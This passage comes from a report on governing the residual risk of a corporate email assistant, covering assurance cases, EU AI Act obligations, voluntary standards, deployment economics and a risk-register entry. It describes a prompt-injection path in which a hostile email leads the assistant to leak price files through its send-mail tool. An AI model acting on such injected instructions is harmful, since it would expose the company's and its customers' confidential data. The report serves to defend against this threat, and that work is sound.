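An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written them for decades for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. It starts with a claim, splits the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Part of one for the assistant might read:

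- Claim: when it answers outside mail, the assistant can't disclose more than one customer's prices before a person checks.
  - The file search can open only one customer's folder in a session. Evidence: the file store's settings, and a test in which it refused every other folder.
  - Data can leave only through the send-mail tool. Evidence: the network rules, and a check that no approved address forwards requests elsewhere.
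  - The application holds a second price file sent to a new address on the same day. Evidence: a test with 40 sessions open at once.
- Known gap: the argument covers stolen prices. It doesn't cover a false promise in a reply.

The main advantage of this kind of argument is that somebody has to write the assumptions down, where a critic can challenge them. The second piece of evidence, for example, includes the check that would have mattered in EchoLeak. A critic can do much less with a number such as 1%, and a worst-case limit doesn't by itself explain why anyone should believe it holds. The first line of the argument also states the intended use, so if staff begin using the assistant to approve invoices, any reader can see that the argument no longer covers what the assistant does.

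But a long document can persuade people even when it is wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe. The company should give its assurance case to someone whose job is to find flaws in it, and should pay that person the same whether or not the assistant launches.

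For the email assistant, it makes sense to set the hard limit first, at a loss the company could survive. The company can then use estimates to choose between protections below that limit, where it can tolerate being wrong by a factor of five. A short assurance case is most useful for the limit, since everything else depends on it.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on remaining risk cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. An assistant that replies to suppliers is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the personnel department started using it to rank job applicants.

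The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life, with regular reviews. The provider's measures must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable". The overall judgment is a separate test. For example, a company might accept each of ten risks of £50,000 a year but refuse a total of £500,000 a year.

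Under the article, providers should also give priority to removing or reducing risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They should then add controls for the risks they can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. An on-screen warning would be a poor substitute for removing a tool the assistant doesn't need. Providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

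The article doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. A draft European standard, which iTeh's *AI Risk Management* reproduces in part, is meant to help providers comply. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the level either. Two providers of similar systems could therefore set quite different thresholds, as long as each could justify its own.

Article 9 concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't cover the £2 million that a leaked price list might cost the company, and the draft standard expressly excludes risks that organisations themselves face. Leaked salary files could count, because the harm falls on employees, who never agreed to accept it. This distinction is worth keeping even where the Act doesn't apply, because a sales director can accept a loss to the sales budget but has much less right to accept one on behalf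 of colleagues or suppliers.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the law doesn't demand perfect resistance. The article's examples of AI-specific attacks include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover prompt injection, though they don't mention it by name.

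Neither article's requirements apply to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July, changed the Act partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. An annotated copy of *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to other EU rules. The draft risk standard went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 March 2027, which would give providers about eight months to apply it before the first deadline.

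A company outside the high-risk rules still has legal duties. Data protection law covers the personal information in its mail, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* points to two parallel EU cybersecurity regimes, NIS2 for sectors such as energy and health, and DORA for financial firms.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, applies to any sector and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "govern", NIST advises organisations to match the amount of risk management to their risk tolerance, define who is responsible, and decide how often to review. The 2023 version is still current, but NIST is revising it, partly because the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those deletions would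 not affect the advice on tolerance and review.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can be certified as meeting it. The identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so it covers the email assistant's company even if a supplier built everything. Cyberday's *6.1.3*, a compliance vendor's summary of the clause on treating risk, explains that the organisation must write a treatment plan and justify which controls it includes or leaves out. Designated managers must then give formal approval, the signature in step 6, to the plan and any residual risk the organisation accepts.

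A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing AI risk. It doesn't establish that a particular assistant is safe, because the standard avoids specific guidance on how to carry out processes such as risk management, and a company could follow its own procedure but use a bad estimate.

ETSI's standard is more specific about security. European standards bodies adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It contains many provisions with the word "shall", but these bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or have to under a contract or another rule. Several bear directly on the remaining risk:

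- Operators choose controls in line with their corporate risk tolerance, and may take cost into account.
- Developers tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators tell users. The invented company adapted a supplier's model into its own assistant, so it is both developer and operator and has to warn its staff itself.
- A new setting or configuration option calls for a fresh look at the risks.
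- Developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests.

The standard also states that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied controls, so a reviewer who finds no remaining risk has probably missed something.

Batzolis and colleagues compared NIST's framework, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found the same gap in all three. The requirements that produce evidence, such as documentation and logs, apply mostly around deployment, but suppliers make the most consequential choices, such as which data to train on, much earlier and with less outside scrutiny. The company can collect good evidence about its own permissions and tests but will have little about how its supplier trained the model, which is another reason to base the assurance case on code that the company controls.

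### Deciding not to deploy

The history of SQL injection supports David C's warning against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Most websites came to depend on databases before dealing with the flaw, and breaches continued for about a decade until better defaults made the flaw rare. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. The Five Eyes agencies go further and advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks for now.

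A company that forgoes automation also loses its benefits, and there is little good evidence on how large that loss is. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed one safeguard acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". That is one person's opinion about one design, so a company has to estimate the loss for itself.

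Suppose the assistant saves each of 500 employees ten minutes a day over 220 working days. At £30 an hour, that is worth £550,000 a year. A version that only prepares drafts might save seven minutes, worth £385,000, so letting the assistant send mail by itself adds £165,000 a year. If we assume, generously to the draft-only version, that it would never leak the price list, automatic sending is not worthwhile at an expected loss of £2 million, and falls slightly short at £200,000. It becomes worthwhile when the limit on damage reduces the expected loss to £50,000.

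The calculation suggests that the company should decide on each of the assistant's powers separately, because it can usually allow some and refuse others. It could allow summaries everywhere, allow automatic replies only about delivery dates, and block access to salary files. Refusing the assistant entirely doesn't remove the risk if employees then paste the same emails into a chatbot the company doesn't control.

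The figures on both sides are uncertain, and a company can easily overestimate the minutes saved. Even a good average doesn't justify going ahead if a single mistake could bankrupt the company or injure someone and no limit in code can prevent it. This would apply to an assistant with authority to pay any invoice from the company's main account, or one that could change patients' prescriptions without a pharmacist's check.

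### A register entry for the assistant

A risk register is a list of an organisation's risks, with an owner and a decision for each. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft open for comment until 7 December, recommends using such registers to bring risks from individual systems to the attention of senior leaders, who otherwise might never hear of them. The company's entry for the stolen price list could look like this:

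| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outside email causes the assistant to send internal prices to an attacker. |
| Assets | Next year's prices for all customers, worth about £2 million to competitors |
| Attack path | Hostile email, model, file search, send-mail tool |
| Protections that limit damage | One customer's folder per session; one price file a day to new addresses, with others held for a person |
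| Protections that make success rarer | Model's training; automated reviewer for messages with internal files |
| Detection | Alert on two blocked messages to the same unfamiliar address; full log of tool calls |
| Estimated frequency | One success a year, from 100 attacks at 1%; 63% chance of at least one |
| Estimated damage | £50,000 per incident; £50,000 a year on average |
| Confidence | Low for frequency, because the number of attacks is a guess. Moderate for damage, because code enforces the file limits but sales staff estimated the value |
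| Not covered | False promises in replies; leaks of salary files (separate entries) |
| Decision | Reduce with the file limits, then accept what remains. The company rejected a draft-only version because it would give up about £165,000 a year in saved time. |
| Accepted by | Sales director, within a limit of £100,000 a year set by the board |
| Date accepted | 4 December 2026 |
| Next review | 4 March 2027; without renewal, the assistant prepares drafts only |
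| Earlier review if | The model, system prompt, tools, permissions or data sources change; any price file reaches the wrong person; a tester gets past a file limit; one customer's prices become worth more than £50,000 |
| Open action | Security lead to test the daily limit with 40 simultaneous sessions by 18 December 2026. Until it passes, a person releases every price file. |
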